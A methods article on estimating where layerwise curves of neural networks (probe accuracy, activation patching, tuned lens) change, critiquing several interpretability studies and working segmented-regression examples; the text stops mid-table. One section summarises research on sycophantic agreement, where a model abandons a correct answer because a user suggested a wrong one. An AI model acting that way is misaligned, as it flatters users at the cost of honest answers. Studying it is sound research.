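# Changepoint detection and uncertainty for layer-by-layer measurements of neural networks

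## Layerwise curves and what it means to say they have a boundary

Changepoint detection is the branch of statistics that deals with ordered measurements whose behaviour changes somewhere in the sequence, such as a river's yearly flow before and after a dam is built. Statisticians ask whether there was a change, where it occurred, and how far off the estimated position might be. The same questions come up in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. A network processes its input in a fixed sequence of layers. Researchers often take one measurement at every layer, plot it against layer number to get a layerwise curve, and conclude that processing changes at a particular layer, the boundary.

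Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a long list of numbers, a vector. Every layer computes an update and adds it to these vectors. The update has two parts: attention, which moves information from one token to another, and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which works on each token's vector separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the running total the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

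$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{attention}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the input. A layer cannot overwrite the stream. It can only add to it, and as Elhage and colleagues point out, what one layer has added stays there unless a later layer actively deletes it. The stream after layer 21 is therefore the stream after layer 20 plus one more update, and measurements at the two layers will tend to agree for that reason alone.

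### Three measurements that give a curve

A linear probe is a simple classifier, trained separately from the network, that predicts some property of the input from the vector at one layer. Alain and Bengio introduced the method for image networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The curve is the probe's accuracy at each layer on inputs it did not see in training.

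The logit lens applies the network's last operation, a matrix that turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, to the vectors at earlier layers. The resulting curve shows, for instance, how highly the network's final answer ranks at each layer. A variant called the tuned lens first applies a learned correction at each layer, because middle layers may hold information in a different format from the final layer.

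Activation patching is an intervention that Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe as three runs. The first runs the model on a clean prompt ("The Eiffel Tower is in") and saves the internal values. The second uses a corrupted prompt ("The Colosseum is in"). The third repeats the corrupted prompt with the saved values put back at a chosen place. The curve plots how much of the preference for "Paris" over "Rome" returns when the researcher restores each layer in turn, typically on a scale from 0 to 1.

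These curves measure different things, so their boundaries may fall at different layers. High probe accuracy at a layer means that the probed information is available there, but as Barez and colleagues stress, later layers may never use it.

Even in a single clean curve, a boundary can be hard to identify by eye. In ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, Alain and Bengio found that the probes' error rate fell from 0.94 at the first measured block of layers to 0.31 at the sixteenth, with almost no increases along the way. The largest drop, from 0.51 to 0.41, came at one of the three places where the network shrinks the image and increases the number of channels. But at the other two the error hardly moved (0.88 to 0.87, and 0.76 to 0.77), and drops of 0.08 occurred twice at places where the network does neither.

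### Step, kink and smooth transition

Let $y_\ell = m(\ell) + e_\ell$, where $y_\ell$ is the measured value at layer $\ell$, $m(\ell)$ is the value it would have without measurement error, and $e_\ell$ is the error. A claim that the curve has a boundary is a claim about the shape of $m$, and researchers usually mean one of three shapes.

A step is a sudden change of level between two adjacent layers:

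$$m(\ell) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \ell \le \tau \\ a + \delta & \text{if } \ell > \tau \end{cases}$$

The curve sits at $a$ up to layer $\tau$ and at $a+\delta$ from the next layer on. The position $\tau$ is the changepoint.

A kink is a sudden change of slope with no jump:

$$m(\ell) = a + b\,\ell + c\,\max(0,\ \ell - \tau)$$

Before $\tau$ the curve changes by $b$ per layer, and after it by $b + c$.

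A smooth transition spreads the change over several layers. The usual model is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function:

$$m(\ell) = a + \frac{\delta}{1 + e^{-(\ell-\tau)/s}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the midpoint and $s$ sets how gradual the change is. The curve completes 10% of its change at $\tau - s\ln 9$ and 90% at $\tau + s\ln 9$, so the transition width is $2s\ln 9$, or about $4.4s$ layers. As $s$ approaches zero, the sigmoid becomes a step.

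The meaning of "boundary" depends on the shape of the curve. For a step, it is the gap where the level jumps. At a kink, the curve is still on its old line at the changepoint and drifts away only afterwards, so the drift may not exceed the noise until several layers later. For a smooth transition, the boundary is partly a convention. If the width is ten layers, an analyst who reports the 10% point will name a layer five earlier than one who reports the midpoint, even though they agree about the network.

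In practice, a transition may well be smooth. Alain and Bengio describe an earlier attempt to find the layer at which an image network's features stop being general and become specific to its training data. The transition was spread over several layers. Averaging abrupt curves can also produce a smooth one. If the network switches abruptly on every prompt, but the switch falls at different layers between 10 and 20 depending on the prompt, the average over prompts can climb gradually across those layers.

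### Few layers, many prompts

A layerwise curve has as many points as the network has layers. The language model GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, and GPT-2 XL has 48. A step in the curve for GPT-2 Small can fall in only eleven places, between adjacent layers, and an error of one layer is about 8% of the network's depth.

Each point, though, may average many inputs. Zhang and Nanda used 145 pairs of prompts in one experiment and 500 prompts in another; Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, evaluated their models on a million tokens. More prompts make each point more precise but don't add points to the curve. A probe with accuracy 0.7 on 200 test prompts has a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 200}$, or about 0.032. On a million independent prompts it would be about 0.0005, but the curve would still not be a perfect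 step or sigmoid, because the network itself is irregular. Layer 17, for example, really does contribute a little more than layer 18. A statistician fitting a step has to decide whether to treat those irregularities as noise, and the choice depends on what the interval around the boundary is for.

### What could have come out differently

An interval describes how much an estimate would vary if the researcher repeated the study. The researcher might change at least five things when repeating it.

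A layerwise curve depends most obviously on the prompts used to measure it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that patching results hold only for the distribution of prompts used to get them, and the same is true of results from probes and lenses.

A linear probe's accuracy also depends on which examples it was trained on, and sometimes on a further random choice. For one large network, Alain and Bengio kept only a random subset of the features at each layer. These sources of variation remain even though, as they note, fitting a linear probe with the standard loss is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

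The boundary may also depend on the model's training seed, the random number that fixes its initial weights and the order of its training data, because a different seed gives a different network.

Switching to a different model is a larger change, and it is not the same as taking another sample from the same population. Lad and colleagues compared Pythia models, which run attention and MLP in parallel, with GPT-2 models, which run them one after the other. When they swapped the last two layers, Pythia's predictions collapsed, while GPT-2's stayed largely intact.

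Finally, the analyst's settings can matter as much as anything above. Zhang and Nanda patched the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL on factual prompts after corrupting the subject in one of two ways. When they added random noise to the subject, the curve had a clear peak around layer 16. When they replaced it with a similar subject, the peak no longer stood out. Across their settings, the noise method gave peaks two to five times as high. They do not conclude that the noise result is an illusion, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, token replacement gave the sharper concentration. In the GPT-2 XL experiment, they also followed earlier work in restoring five adjacent layers at a time. Neighbouring points on such a curve share four of their five layers, so a single decisive layer would raise five points in a row.

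The location of a boundary can also depend on the rule used to define it. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) places a transition at the earliest layer where the permitted answers fill all the top ranks. Four tokens must do so on a test with options A to D, but only two on a task with the labels "positive" and "negative", so part of any difference in transition layer between the two tasks may come from the rule.

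Analysts choose their settings rather than sampling them at random from a population, so the resulting variation does not fit naturally into an uncertainty interval. It seems better to report the range of answers across reasonable settings. For the random sources of variation, it is useful to ask which population the interval is meant to cover.

| Population | What stays fixed | What varies | What counts as one observation |
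|---|---|---|---|
| This model on these prompts | The model and the prompts | Probe training, if there is any | A fitted probe |
| This model on the task | The model | The prompts as well | A prompt |
| Models trained this way | The design, the data and the training recipe | The training seed as well | A trained model |

An interval for the top row can be very narrow. For a patching curve with fixed settings it has no width at all, because the same model on the same prompts returns essentially the same numbers. Most researchers probably want an interval for at least the middle row. An interval for the bottom row can't be estimated from a single trained model, however many prompts are used. If accuracy at some layer varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03, one model's accuracy estimates the average over seeds with a standard error of about 0.044 on 200 prompts, and still 0.03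 on a million.

### Errors that neighbouring layers share

The standard error of 0.032 applies to a single point on the curve, but a boundary depends on differences between points. Researchers usually test every layer on the same prompts, and the residual stream holds mostly the same sum at adjacent layers. If the probe misclassifies an ambiguous prompt at layer 20, it will probably do so at layer 21 too. When a sample happens to contain many such prompts, measured accuracy is too low at both layers, an effect called cross-layer correlation.

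Let $\sigma$ be the standard error at each of two layers and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}$$

With $\sigma = 0.032$, this is about 0.046 if the errors are independent and about 0.014 if their correlation is 0.9.

The uncertainty in a change between layers depends on how correlated the probes' errors are. Two probes that are each right on 70% of 200 prompts will disagree on about 84 of them if their errors are independent, and on about 8 if the correlation is 0.9. Only the prompts on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. If accuracy rises by 0.03 from one layer to the next, a net gain of six prompts, the rise is about two standard errors with a correlation of 0.9 but well below one with independent errors. Separate error bars around each point would overlap heavily and hide the rise.

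Correlated errors can also make a boundary appear where there is none. An error that every layer shares equally moves the whole curve up or down and leaves the boundary where it was, but an error shared by only a run of layers shifts that stretch relative to the rest, which looks much like a step. If each of the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL has a standard error of 0.032, and the correlation between layers is multiplied by 0.9 with each layer of distance, the difference between the average of the first 24 layers and the average of the last 24 has a standard error of about 0.028. Assuming independence would give 0.009. That assumption therefore makes a change between long stretches look about three times as certain as it is, although it makes a jump between neighbouring layers look less certain than it is. The factor of 0.9 is only illustrative, and a real study would need to estimate the correlations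 from its own prompts.

### What rests on a boundary

Some theories of how language models work are largely claims about boundaries. Lad and colleagues, for example, propose four successive stages of inference, but caution that the boundaries are fuzzy and the stages can overlap. If a boundary's position is uncertain by a quarter of the network, it is hard to say that two models share it.

Layer boundaries also have practical uses. Barez and colleagues describe localisation, the search for the layers where a behaviour or piece of knowledge is located, as a standard first step before editing a model's stored facts, steering its behaviour or training a probe to monitor it. Pruning, which removes layers to save computation, also requires a judgement about which layers the model can do without. A misplaced boundary probably does the least harm in monitoring, because an engineer can train probes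 at several layers and keep whichever detects best on held-out data. Engineers can also check whether an edit worked. A theory of stages has no such test, so it depends much more on the statistics of the curve.

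## How published studies locate a boundary, and why few report uncertainty

The simplest way to find a boundary is to plot the curve and look for the place where it turns. Some researchers instead use a written rule, such as a threshold or a geometric construction, that returns a layer number. Anyone who applies the rule to the same curve gets the same layer. But the rule doesn't measure how far that layer would move if someone repeated the study, and published studies often don't report this.

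### Reading the plot

Lad and colleagues arrived at their four stages of inference mainly by plotting several measurements against depth and comparing the shapes of the curves. One curve shows how much the model's output changes when they delete each layer. Another shows how much attention goes to the previous five tokens. Two more show the number of "prediction neurons", which raise the probability of particular next tokens, and "suppression neurons", which lower it. In the first stage, detokenization, early layers join the pieces of words and names. In the second, feature engineering, the model builds more abstract features without getting much closer to a prediction. In the third, prediction ensembling, many components raise the probability of plausible next tokens. In the fourth, residual sharpening, the last layers remove candidates that only add noise.

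Each stage has a typical signature but no numerical rule for locating it. Prediction ensembling starts roughly halfway through the model, and residual sharpening covers the layers where suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons, so different curves mark different boundaries. Lad and colleagues also describe a phase transition at the start of the model's second half. In physics the term often means an abrupt change, but in their table of signatures they list the transition as in progress during the third stage, which sounds more like a change spread over many layers.

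They give no interval for any of these boundaries, which is probably acceptable for a claim this coarse. The halfway point of GPT-2 XL is layer 24, and the account would still hold if the change came at layer 20 or 28. The NeurIPS version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, also presents the stages as a hypothesis, motivated by the finding that deleting or swapping layers does the most damage near the two ends of the network. But boundaries read from a plot can't support finer comparisons, such as whether the third stage begins earlier in one model than in another, because two people reading the same plot might differ by more than the two models do.

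### The layer where two curves cross

*Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) makes the stronger claim that Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have a sharp transition from processing the context to forming the prediction.

Their main test uses prompts such as "Four months from March is", with every combination of twelve intervals and twelve months. At each layer they steered the model towards a different answer, using either input or output steering. Input steering acts on a word in the prompt. To change the month, they subtracted one month's average vector from another's and added the difference to the month's token, and they did the same with the interval. Output steering acts on the final token, from which the model produces its answer, and uses differences between the average vectors for prompts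 that led to different answers. The curves show how far each kind of steering shifted the model's preference towards the new answer. Input steering had most of its effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and output steering in the last third.

An appendix defines the boundary as the intermediate layer where the curves for steering the output and steering the interval are closest. Haim and McNamee repeated the experiment with days of the week and with clock times, and found the boundary in a consistent place. They also tried a second rule, which lightly smooths the curves and places the boundary where their difference changes sign. Under that rule, the boundaries for the three tasks agreed to within 2.5% of the model's depth, or less than one layer in a 32-layer network.

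A crossing gives a location, but it isn't evidence that the change is sharp. Suppose that in a 32-layer network the effect of input steering falls steadily as $1 - \ell/32$ and the effect of output steering rises steadily as $\ell/32$. The curves cross at layer 16, although neither changes abruptly. The location of the crossing also depends on how strong the two interventions are. If the researcher doubles the output vector and its effect doubles, the curves meet where $1 - \ell/32 = 2\ell/32$, at about layer 11. Haim and McNamee add the average differences without rescaling them, which avoids one arbitrary choice, but there is no reason to expect the two kinds of vector to be equally powerful.

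The description "sharp" is therefore based on how the curves look. Fitting a sigmoid would have given a width for the transition. The agreement between tasks is better evidence for the boundary's location, because it comes from three different sets of prompts. However, all three sets involve counting around a cycle, and the boundary might be elsewhere for other kinds of prompts.

### Thresholds

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) defined their rule more carefully in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*. Sycophantic agreement occurs when a model that can answer a question correctly switches to a wrong answer because the user suggested it. Chen and colleagues wanted to know at which layer the model retrieves its answer to a multiple-choice question, and whether the user's opinion reaches the last token before that happens.

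They located retrieval with activation patching, using prompts that contain no opinion. In the plain run the model correctly answers D, say, for helium. In the label-swapped run they exchanged the letters of two options, so that helium became B and the model's answer changed to B as well. They then copied the last token's vector from the plain run into the label-swapped run, one layer at a time. If $\Delta$ is the model's score for D minus its score for B, the recovery at layer $\ell$ is

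$$r_\ell = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(\ell) - \Delta_{\text{swapped}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{swapped}}}$$

A recovery of 1 means the copied vector fully restored the answer D. Before retrieval, the last token's vector contains no information about the answer, so copying it should give a recovery near 0.

Chen and colleagues define the critical layer as the last one at which the median recovery over prompts stays below 0.1. It is layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 17 in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and layer 27 in Gemma-2-9B-it. (They number layers from 0, so layer 16 is the seventeenth. Differences in numbering alone can put two papers one layer apart.)

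They checked the result in several ways. Any threshold between 0.050 and 0.131 gives the same layer in all three models. A rule based on individual prompts, which takes the last layer at which no prompt reaches 50% recovery, also gives that layer. They also applied the logit lens to the plain run, comparing only the four answer letters. At the critical layer, the correct answer had a probability of 0.23, 0.31 and 0.21 in the three models, where guessing would give 0.25. One layer later, it was above 0.4 in all three.

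The critical layer changes once the threshold exceeds the median recovery at the next layer. The range of thresholds ends at 0.131, so in one of the models, median recovery just after the critical layer is only about 0.131. In all three models, the median passes 0.66 within two layers of the critical layer. In the model with the 0.131 limit, the curve therefore goes from at most 0.05 to about 0.13 and then to more than 0.66. Its largest jump comes one layer after the gap that the rule selects, and a step fitted to the same curve would probably put the changepoint at that jump.

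Whether 0.131 is safely above the threshold of 0.1 depends on the standard error of the median at that layer. If the standard error were 0.02, about 6% of repeat studies would find a median below 0.1 and identify the next layer instead. If it were 0.01, about 0.1% would. The threshold check can't distinguish these cases, because it reuses the same prompts each time.

The other checks reuse the prompts too. The rule about individual prompts depends entirely on the most extreme prompt. Adding prompts can move the result to an earlier layer but never to a later one, so the rule would be a poor way to compare studies of different sizes. From 2,476 candidate questions, Chen and colleagues kept only those that the model answered correctly, still answered correctly when the letters or answer texts were swapped, and got wrong when the user suggested a wrong option. An interval computed from these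 prompts would apply only to questions of that kind.

The paper's central claim is that a wrong opinion in the prompt arrives before retrieval starts. When Chen and colleagues patched the plain run into prompts that contain such an opinion, recovery in Llama began to rise at around layer 12, well before layer 17, where retrieval starts. They used an explicit rule to locate the later boundary but seem to have read the earlier one from the plot, although a gradual rise is harder to place than a jump. The order does not depend on layer 12 being exactly right, because they also found attention heads before the critical layer that carry the opinion. On prompts where every answer had been sycophantic, replacing the output of the four strongest heads with their output from the plain run reduced the share of sycophantic answers to 13.5%. The evidence for the order is good, but the size of the gap,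 about five layers, is much less certain.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) applies a threshold to probes, defining the onset layer as the first at which a probe's accuracy on test sentences reaches 0.6. Guessing would give 0.5. One of the datasets has 40 pairs of test sentences. If the 80 sentences were independent, the accuracy of a probe that had learned nothing would have a standard error of about 0.056, so 0.6 is less than two standard errors above guessing. The smaller of the two models has 16 layers, so an early onset could occur by chance at any of several layers. One remedy is to calibrate the onset rule on simulated data.

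### The knee of a smoothed curve

A knee is the point where a curve bends most, such as where a steep rise levels off. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) looks for knees in eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

They trained a tuned lens at every layer. From the correction matrix that each lens learns, they kept a fixed number of input directions, those to which the lens applies the strongest corrections. They then measured how similar these directions are at neighbouring layers, from 0 if the two sets are at right angles to 1 if they span the same space. The similarity rises in early layers, stays roughly level and then falls. They took the two bends in this curve as the boundaries between three phases.

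To find the bends, they smoothed the curve with Gaussian weights (a bell-shaped average with a standard deviation of 2 layers) and split it at mid-depth, $m = \lfloor L/2 \rfloor$ in a network of $L$ layers. They then drew a chord, a straight line, from the first point to the midpoint, and chose the layer where the curve lies farthest from it. Writing $\tilde{s}_\ell$ for the smoothed curve and spelling out the distance to the line, the first boundary is

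$$b_1 = \arg\max_{1 \le \ell \le m} \frac{\left|(m-1)(\tilde{s}_\ell - \tilde{s}_1) - (\ell-1)(\tilde{s}_m - \tilde{s}_1)\right|}{\sqrt{(m-1)^2 + (\tilde{s}_m - \tilde{s}_1)^2}}$$

The denominator is the same for every layer, so this amounts to finding the largest vertical gap between curve and chord. The second boundary, $b_2$, comes from the same calculation with a chord from the midpoint to the last point. The method adapts Kneedle, an algorithm for finding knees in the performance curves of computer systems.

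Lombardo and colleagues found that the boundaries moved by 1 to 3 layers depending on how many directions they kept, so they ran the calculation with 5%, 10% and 15% of the possible directions and took the most common result, or the median if all three differed. On average across the eight models, the first phase took up 19.8% ± 6.9% of the depth, the second 59.0% ± 12.4% and the third 21.2% ± 8.6%.

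The chord method finds a boundary whether or not the curve has a knee, because some layer is always farthest from the chord. A parabola that rises from zero at the first layer to a peak at mid-depth and falls back to zero at the last has no phases, because its slope changes at a constant rate. The chord method still puts boundaries at one quarter and three quarters of the depth, which gives phases of 25%, 50% and 25%. All three shares lie within the spreads that Lombardo and colleagues report.

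The parabola also shows that the data may only weakly determine where a knee falls. In a 48-layer network, moving the first boundary by 2.4 layers reduces the distance to the chord by only 4%, so a small error in the curve could shift the boundary by a couple of layers. The boundaries moved about as much when the number of directions changed.

Some of the evidence for three phases is weaker than it looks. In an appendix, Lombardo and colleagues cite as confirmation that the first boundary always falls in the first half of the network and the second in the second half, but the split at mid-depth guarantees this. They also show that smooth single-humped functions fit the curves well, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation that the fit accounts for) of at least 0.9 in most models and 0.75 at worst. The fit supports a rise, a plateau and a fall, but not abrupt boundaries between them, since the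 fitted functions are smooth.

Smoothing makes it even harder to judge how abrupt a transition is. Gaussian weights with a standard deviation of 2 layers turn a perfect step into a transition about five layers wide. The paper counts 27 layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so five layers is nearly a fifth of the model's depth, which is about the average length of the first phase.

The best evidence against the parabola explanation comes from comparing models of different depth. If the phases came only from applying the chord method to one smooth shape, stretched to fit each network, all three would grow in proportion to depth. In the Qwen family, the third phase instead occupied about the same number of layers in every model, and the second boundary moved one layer later for each layer added, rather than the 0.75 layers expected from a parabola. The OLMo models fit this pattern less well. Their first boundary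 moved by 0.26 layers per added layer, almost exactly the parabola's 0.25, and their second by 0.88. The size of each layer's update, which is measured without the chord, also grows sharply near the end of the network, by up to ten times. These results are good evidence that the last layers of these models behave differently, but weaker evidence for a boundary at any particular layer.

### What the reported spreads measure

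| Study | How it places the boundary | What it reports about stability | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | By eye, from several curves | A warning that boundaries are fuzzy | Nothing |
| Haim and McNamee | Layer where two steering curves are closest | Agreement within 2.5% of depth, by a second rule | The task |
| Chen and colleagues | Last layer with median recovery below 0.1 | Same layer for thresholds from 0.050 to 0.131 | The threshold |
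| Lombardo and colleagues | Layer farthest from a chord | Shifts of 1 to 3 layers | The number of directions kept |
| Lombardo and colleagues | The same | Spreads of 6.9 to 12.4 percentage points | The model |
| Reblitz-Richardson | First layer with probe accuracy of 0.6 | A warning that the peak layer is unstable | The probe seed |

The first four studies make claims about where processing changes, but none gives a confidence interval for the layer. Reblitz-Richardson declines to draw conclusions from the layer where moral information peaks in a 7-billion-parameter model, because the peak moves when the probes are trained with a different seed. These five papers are a small, non-random sample, so they can't establish how often interpretability researchers omit intervals.

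The spreads in the table are not substitutes for uncertainty intervals, because an interval has to allow for new data and changing a setting reuses the same data. The 5%, 10% and 15% versions of Lombardo and colleagues' curve all come from the same trained lenses, and the directions kept at 5% are also among those kept at 10% and 15%. If an accident of training shifted the knee from layer 10 to layer 13, all three versions might well place it at layer 13. Agreement between settings shows that the choice of setting matters little, but the result could still change with a new lens.

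A spread across models reflects real differences between the models as well as errors in the individual estimates. Suppose the last phase always takes exactly six layers. It will make up 25% of a 24-layer network and 12.5% of a 48-layer one, so its share will have a sizeable spread even if the researcher knows both boundaries perfectly. When models agree closely, their separate errors are probably small, but any error they share won't show up in the spread. Lombardo and colleagues trained every lens on the same text, so they can't tell from the spread across models whether other text would have moved all the boundaries together.

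### Possible reasons for the missing intervals

One possible reason few studies report uncertainty about the boundary is that the error bands on their plots already look like a statement of uncertainty. Chen and colleagues shade the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile of prompts around their patching curves, and Haim and McNamee shade one standard deviation on some of theirs. It is conjecture that authors or readers take these bands for uncertainty about the boundary.

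Both kinds of band show how much individual prompts differ, so neither measures the uncertainty of the median or mean. That uncertainty shrinks as the researcher adds prompts, while the bands stay about the same width. If recovery is roughly normally distributed, the standard error of the median is about 0.93 times the distance between the two quartiles, divided by the square root of the number of prompts. With quartiles 0.2 apart and 400 prompts, the standard error is about 0.009.

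The bands are also vertical, while uncertainty about a boundary is horizontal. For the point where a curve crosses a threshold, the two are roughly related by

$$\text{standard error of the position} \approx \frac{\text{standard error of the value}}{\text{slope of the curve at the crossing}}$$

If the values on a curve have a standard error of 0.01, the point where the curve crosses its threshold has a standard error of about 0.03 layers when the curve rises 0.3 per layer, but two layers when it rises only 0.005 per layer. The error bands around the curve could be equally wide in both cases.

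A second explanation is that no simple formula gives the standard error of a layer selected by a rule. For an average, the formula is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and most software will calculate it. A selected layer is a whole number, so a slight change in the data either leaves it unchanged or moves it by at least one layer. The approximation above breaks down when the curve jumps between layers, and it doesn't apply to a peak, where the slope is zero. Statisticians have methods for these cases, including resampling, so the lack of a simple formula makes uncertainty less convenient to report but doesn't prevent it. It is plausible that this inconvenience discourages researchers, but that is again conjecture.

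The computing time needed for repeated runs is easier to document. Lombardo and colleagues report that training the lenses took up to about four days for a 32-billion-parameter model on a server with two graphics processors. At that rate, twenty repetitions would take up to about 80 days. Resampling test prompts can't replace these repetitions, because their curve is computed from the lens matrices alone. For the 1-billion-parameter models, though, training took only a few hours, so a few repetitions would have been feasible.

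The patching study lacks an interval over prompts, though computing one would take little computation. Chen and colleagues say that no single job took more than four hours on one graphics processor. Once they have the recovery for every prompt at every layer, they can redraw the prompts and apply the rule again without running the model. For 400 prompts and 32 layers, this means resampling a table of 12,800 numbers, which an ordinary laptop can do a thousand times in seconds. Very few research groups could compute intervals over training seeds, since that would require training Llama again from scratch.

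It may also be unclear what population an uncertainty interval should describe. Haim and McNamee used all 144 combinations of month and interval in their template, so there is no sampling error in the usual sense. A bootstrap would treat these 144 prompts as a sample from a larger set of similar prompts, which the researcher would have to define. The agreement they report across tasks is probably more informative than a bootstrap interval.

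Finally, there may be no norm that requires an interval, though the evidence for this is indirect. Chen and colleagues used a section of their appendix to show that the threshold doesn't matter, so they clearly expected readers to ask about it, but they may not have expected questions about new prompts. Reblitz-Richardson gives a range over repetitions for another kind of onset, the point in training at which probes first detect a moral distinction that depends on context. It came at step 5,000 when averaged over four seeds, and between steps 4,000 and 7,000 in individual runs. Studies could report a layer in the same format.

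### When sampling error is small enough to ignore

Researchers could reply that with enough prompts, an interval would only confirm the layer they already reported. This is very likely true for some curves. A few hundred prompts would probably narrow the critical layer to one or two candidates in two of the three models that Chen and colleagues studied, and perhaps in all three.

Lad and colleagues averaged over a million tokens, and sampling error in their curves should be tiny even though tokens from the same passage are not independent. If passages are 1,000 tokens long and the measurements within a passage have a correlation of 0.01, a million tokens carry about as much information as

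$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1 + 999 \times 0.01} \approx 91{,}000$$

independent ones. That is still plenty for a claim about the middle of the network.

The reply works less well for flat curves. On one of Reblitz-Richardson's datasets, probes in a 16-layer model averaged about 95% accuracy across all layers after the first few thousand training steps. When so many layers do almost equally well, one or two test sentences can decide which has the highest accuracy. More test sentences would help, but separating two layers whose true accuracies are almost equal would take an enormous number, and it would hardly matter which was higher.

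More data also can't correct a measurement whose meaning changes with depth. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much random noise a layer's vector could take before a probe's accuracy fell below 0.6. Late layers seemed to tolerate 7 to 15 times as much as early ones. But the vectors were about eight times as large in late layers, so the same amount of noise disturbed them less. When noise was measured relative to vector size, the ratio fell to about 2. A boundary estimated from the original curve could have had a very narrow interval, even though much of the change came from the growing vectors.

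It helps to report sampling error even when it is negligible. In versions of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, Chen and colleagues place the start of answer retrieval at layer 17, and Haim and McNamee find that output steering takes over after about two thirds of the layers, or around layer 21. The studies used different prompts and measured different things, so the two boundaries need not agree. But if each study had reported an interval over prompts for its boundary, readers could at least tell whether the gap of about four layers is too large to be sampling error.

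## Fitting a step or a kink by segmented regression

Segmented regression fits a model to the curve, whereas threshold, crossing and chord methods pick a layer from the curve directly. The model consists of two levels or two straight lines, one on each side of a changepoint whose position is unknown. The analyst chooses the position that gives the best fit, and can then compare that fit numerically with the fit of other shapes.

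### Trying every layer

To fit a step to a curve with $L$ layers, the analyst supposes that it falls after layer $k$, averages the values on each side, and adds up the squared distances from those averages:

$$S(k) = \sum_{\ell \le k} (y_\ell - \bar{y}_{\text{left}})^2 + \sum_{\ell > k} (y_\ell - \bar{y}_{\text{right}})^2$$

The analyst repeats this for every $k$ from 1 to $L-1$ and keeps the $k$ with the smallest squared error. This is also the maximum-likelihood estimate (the one that makes the observed values most probable) if the errors are independent and normal with the same spread at every layer (Grønneberg, Hermansen and Hjort, 2026, *Estimation, inference and model selection for jump regression models*). Errors at neighbouring layers are not independent, but the search still works as a way to fit the curve.

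Here is an invented accuracy curve for a probe in a 12-layer network, with the squared error of a step after each layer:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 50 | 51 | 50 | 52 | 51 | 58 | 66 | 73 | 80 | 81 | 80 | 82 |
| Squared error of a step after this layer | 1888 | 1647 | 1314 | 983 | 508 | 242 | 265 | 533 | 1028 | 1464 | 1783 | – |

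The best-fitting step comes after layer 6 and goes from 52% to 77%. It reduces the squared error of a constant fit, 2117, by 89%, which seems like strong support for a boundary there.

A straight line from the first layer to the last has a squared error of 211.5, so it fits better than the best step with one parameter fewer. A curve that stays flat to layer 5, rises steadily to layer 9 and is flat afterwards has a squared error of only about 5.7. Accuracy in this example climbs over four layers, and nothing special happens between layers 6 and 7.

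Like the chord method, the search returns a layer whatever the shape of the curve. If accuracy rose by the same amount at each of the 12 layers, the best step would again come after layer 6, because that is the middle. An analyst who fits only a step therefore can't tell from the estimated layer whether the curve has a step. They should at least report the squared errors of a constant and a straight line alongside that of the step. They also need a test to judge whether an improvement is larger than chance would produce, and a separate comparison to choose between a step and a sigmoid.

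The step's location is also sensitive to small changes in the data. If layer 7 had scored 65% instead of 66%, the best-fitting step would have come after layer 7, because that layer's score is almost halfway between the two fitted levels.

When the true curve is not a step, the search estimates what Grønneberg and colleagues call the "least false" changepoint, where a step comes closest to the true curve. This changepoint is well defined, and the estimate converges to it with enough data. On a gradual rise, though, it depends on the lengths of the flat stretches at either end as well as on the rise, so adding a few layers to one plateau can shift it.

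### A kink that falls between layers

The two lines of a kink can meet between layers, for example at layer 5.4. One way to fit a kink is a grid search, which fits two lines joined at each candidate position and keeps the position that fits best.

Muggeo proposed a faster method in *Estimating regression models with unknown break-points* (2003). He describes it again in the article on his software package, *segmented* (Muggeo, 2008). The difficulty is that the kink model is not linear in the changepoint, so ordinary regression can't estimate it directly. Muggeo's solution is to start from a guess $\psi$ and fit a model that is linear:

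$$a + \beta_1 \ell + \beta_2 \max(0,\ \ell - \psi) - \gamma\, I(\ell > \psi)$$

The last term allows a gap of size $\gamma$ between the two lines, because $I$ is 0 before $\psi$ and 1 beyond it.

1. Choose a starting position $\psi$.
2. Fit the model above by ordinary regression. With layer number as the only variable, this amounts to fitting one line to the layers up to $\psi$ and a separate line to the rest.
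3. Replace $\psi$ with $\psi + \gamma/\beta_2$, the gap divided by the difference in slope. This is the point where the two lines cross.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the gap is practically zero.

The first nine layers of the invented curve contain a single kink, and the method works well on them. If the search starts at layer 3, the left line is flat at 50.3 and the right line rises by 6.1 per layer. The lines are 8.4 apart at layer 3, so the next position is $3 + 8.4/6.1$, or about 4.37. The position then moves to 5.15 and settles at 5.06. Every whole-number start from layer 2 to layer 7 leads to 5.06.

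On all 12 layers the result depends on the starting value:

| Starting layer | Successive positions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.76 | Settles at 3.76 |
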